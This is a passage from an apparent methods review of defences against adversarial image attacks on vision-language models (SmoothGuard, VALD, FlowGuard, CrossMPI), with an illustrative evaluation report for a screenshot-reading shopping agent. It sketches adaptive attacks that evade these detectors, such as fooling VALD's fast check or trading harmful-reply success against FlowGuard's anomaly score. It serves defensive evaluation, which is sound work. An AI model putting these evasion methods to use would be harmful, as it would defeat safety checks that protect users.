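SmoothGuard, VALD and FlowGuard are defences. The CrossMPI paper presents an attack and tests it against five existing defences. FlowGuard is a detector and doesn't transform the image, but it needs the same kind of test.

| | SmoothGuard | VALD | FlowGuard | CrossMPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack adapted to the defence | No | No | Partly | No |
| Scoring | Judge model | Similarity to human captions | Benchmark labels and rules, with a hand check | Success rate and similarity to the target |
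| Clean cost | Questions about objects and scenes | Captions | Three sets of questions | None |
| Delay per image | None | 1.9 to 22.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds | None |
| Variation between runs | None | None | Five runs | None |

SmoothGuard runs the model on nine noisy copies of the image and one untouched copy. It sorts the ten replies into two clusters by meaning and returns the most typical reply from the larger cluster. In *SmoothGuard*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it with an adversarial image they had prepared in advance and paired with harmful requests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5%.

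This is a grey-box result, because Su and colleagues prepared the image without taking the noise into account. An attacker who averaged over noisy copies could try to control most of the ten replies, and therefore the larger cluster. Su and colleagues also don't report how often LLaVA complies with the same requests when they come with an ordinary photograph, so some of the remaining 23.5% may be unrelated to the adversarial image.

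The other model in the SmoothGuard tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was already hard to attack. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 3.5% to 1.8%, and in the malware category the percentages correspond to a drop from four successes to three out of 44. The researchers chose the noise level using parts of two benchmarks that they also used for the main results. SmoothGuard is designed for audio as well, but they tested it only on images. The evidence supports using noise against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but not the description of SmoothGuard as a "universal defense".

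Kadvil and colleagues report delay unusually well. VALD first compares the image encoder's output for the original image with its output for ten transformed copies. If the outputs are similar enough, the model answers from the original image and skips the rest of the defence. About 95% of clean images take this route, which adds 0.1 seconds to the usual 1.8. Suspicious images go through further checks, and a larger language model may combine the captions of all the copies. The full process takes 22.9 seconds. If 5% of images are attacks, the average is 3.8 seconds. An attacker could exploit the full process by sending many images that only need to look suspicious.

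The fast route is also an obvious target for an adaptive attack. The attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the encoder's output in the same way for the original and all the copies. An image that passed this check would avoid every later stage. None of Kadvil and colleagues' three attacks uses this approach. VALD detected more than 91% of attacked images in every setting on their main dataset, which is good evidence that it works against those attacks, but doesn't support their broader claim that the defence works however the attacker made the perturbation.

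Average caption similarity can also hide factual mistakes. In one VALD example, a noisy image contained two motorcycles, but the captions for most of the transformed copies mentioned three, as did VALD's final caption. VALD also wrongly flagged more clean images on a second dataset when it used the threshold from the first. A service with different images would need to set its own threshold and measure the delay again.

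FlowGuard compares the model's predictions for the first token of its reply when the model receives only the image, only the text, and both. It flags inputs for which the relationship between these predictions is unusual. Yeon and colleagues report the attack budgets, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% and results from repeated runs. Attacks that ignore FlowGuard succeeded less than 15% of the time.

Of the four papers, only theirs includes an attack designed to evade the defence. The attack is optimised to obtain a harmful reply while keeping FlowGuard's measurements close to their average for harmless inputs. A weight sets how much evasion counts in the attack's objective. FlowGuard flags inputs with an anomaly score above 0.5. The last column gives the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 in that column means the detector does no better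 than guessing.

| Weight on evasion | Harmful replies | Anomaly score | Chance the attack looks more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker can obtain harmful replies or avoid detection, but not both. The table supports a trade-off but not this stronger conclusion, because it reports harmful replies and detection separately. With a weight of 1, 42.1% of inputs produced harmful replies, and some of these may also have scored below 0.5 and avoided detection. The share of inputs that did both would show whether the conclusion holds.

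A stronger attack could try many weights between 1 and 10 and keep the best result for each input. It could also target the anomaly score directly. Yeon and colleagues used the distance from the average harmless input instead because the detector's decision rule has no gradient, but an attacker could use a smooth approximation of that rule or a search that doesn't need gradients.

The attack in the CrossMPI paper was built to withstand scaling, rotation, blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not the particular defences the paper tested. The results therefore show how fragile the attack is rather than how strong the defences are. On the model used to build the perturbations, with everyday photographs, JPEG at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to about 13%. SmoothVLM, which hides a random fifth of the pixels in each of five copies and takes a majority answer, lowered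 it to zero. Random rotation by up to 15 degrees lowered it to about 23%, even though the attack was built to withstand rotation. Evaluators should therefore report the range of each transformation that the attack and the defence used, as well as its name.

The paper reports a sample of 500 images per dataset, but many of its percentages fit a sample of 102 or 103. For example, 0.98% is one success out of 102. With 102 images, SmoothVLM's perfect result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3.6%. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy, so it is also unclear how much the defence reduced the model's usefulness. The paper concludes only that existing defences reduce the attack's success and that stronger ones are needed.

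### Official guidance and system cards

Evaluators can take much of their vocabulary from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which correspond to the first two items on the list above. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary and lists people who evaluate AI systems among their main intended readers. The common terms are meant to inform later standards and practice guides. They make results easier to compare, but a company could use them correctly and still test its defence only against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

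System cards, which AI companies publish with new models, contain some results from adaptive attacks. One Anthropic card has separate sections on adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browser use, and covers external testers and a live bug bounty. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It says Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. The Mythos 5.1 card also covers Anthropic's prompt-injection tests.

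The computer-use results are the most relevant to image defences because computer-use agents commonly work from screenshots. But many prompt injections are written instructions, and a model that ignores those may still be vulnerable to a faint pattern in the pixels, so a card should report the two kinds of attack separately. If the product also transforms its inputs, results with and without that step would show how much it contributes.

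An evaluation should also state whether a success rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios, even when the rate is very low. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card for Fable 5, adaptive prompt injections in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% were the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model would be far safer.

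### Cost, attack code and misleading numbers

A full evaluation can take a long time. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image for exact gradients through a diffusion purifier, and at that rate 200 images would take 60 hours for each strength setting. An evaluator can save time by running a faster adaptive attack at every setting and the full attack only on the settings the defender might use. A small adaptive test is also more useful than a large non-adaptive one. If an adaptive attack succeeds on 50 of 60 images, the defence has a serious problem even though the exact rate is uncertain. For JPEG, computing time is a weak reason to skip the adaptive attack, because a differentiable version adds little to the time an ordinary attack takes.

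Publishing attack code helps attackers, but it also helps researchers considerably, because a mistake like the unnecessary BPDA wrapper in Sabre's evaluation can be a single line of code that a paper's description would probably not reveal. The CrossMPI paper comes with its attack code. For a commercial product, a reasonable compromise is to publish the evaluation code and an attack on an open model, and to give finished images that work on the product only to independent evaluators, who should get everything, until the company has had time to respond.

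The most serious objection is that worst-case numbers mislead buyers. A buyer may read 10% robust accuracy as a forecast that 90% of attacks will succeed, when most attackers may never learn about the defence. Reporting the adaptive and non-adaptive results side by side deals with this. Buyers may also compare a careful company's low score with a careless company's high one, which rewards weak tests. This is harder to fix, because any company can run a weak attack and call it adaptive. Independent evaluators who spend similar effort on each product would help, and until they exist buyers should distrust comparisons between scores from different tests.

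### A sample report for a JPEG defence

The sample below is for an imaginary shopping agent that reads screenshots and puts a product in the basket. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows the model's weights, the page, the JPEG step and its quality setting |
| Budget | 8/255 per colour value in one seller's photograph; no change to text or other photographs |
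| Pipeline | 800×800 upload, shrunk to 176×176 by the shop; 960×540 screenshot; JPEG; the model's own resizing |
| Strength setting | Quality 50, the strongest of four settings with a clean cost below 5 points on 200 tuning pages |
| Attack | PGD through the whole pipeline with differentiable JPEG, 500 steps, 5 restarts; also a gradient-free attack; every image scored with the real encoder |
| Random draws | None, because the defence isn't random |
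| Checks | Accuracy of 52%, 33%, 14% and 2% at budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 64/255; doubling the steps lowers accuracy by 1 point; the gradient-free attack does better on only 3 pages |
| Readout and scoring | One run per page; a program checks which product is in the basket |
| Clean cost, ordinary pages | 3.5 points (95% interval 1 to 6): 20 answers spoiled and 6 corrected out of 400 |
| Clean cost, prices and small print | 9 points (95% interval 5 to 13): 33 answers spoiled and 6 corrected out of 300 |
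| Delay and refusals | 6 milliseconds for a typical page, 15 for the slowest 1%; the defence never refuses |
| Test data | 400 pages that played no part in tuning the defence or the attack |
| Not tested | Image-scaling attacks, visible instructions, changes to text |

| Condition (illustrative) | Right product (95% interval) | Attacker's product |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 95% (92–97) | 1% |
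| No defence, attack | 10% (7–13) | 87% |
| JPEG, no attack | 92% (88–94) | 2% |
| JPEG, attack ignores it | 83% (79–86) | 9% |
| JPEG, attack adapted to it | 33% (29–38) | 61% |

The sample's conclusion could read: "JPEG compression at quality 50 stops most attacks that weren't designed to get past it. An attacker who adapts to the compression still gets the wrong product into the basket on 61% of pages, so the agent should ask the user before paying. Customers who rely on small print will notice the loss of detail."
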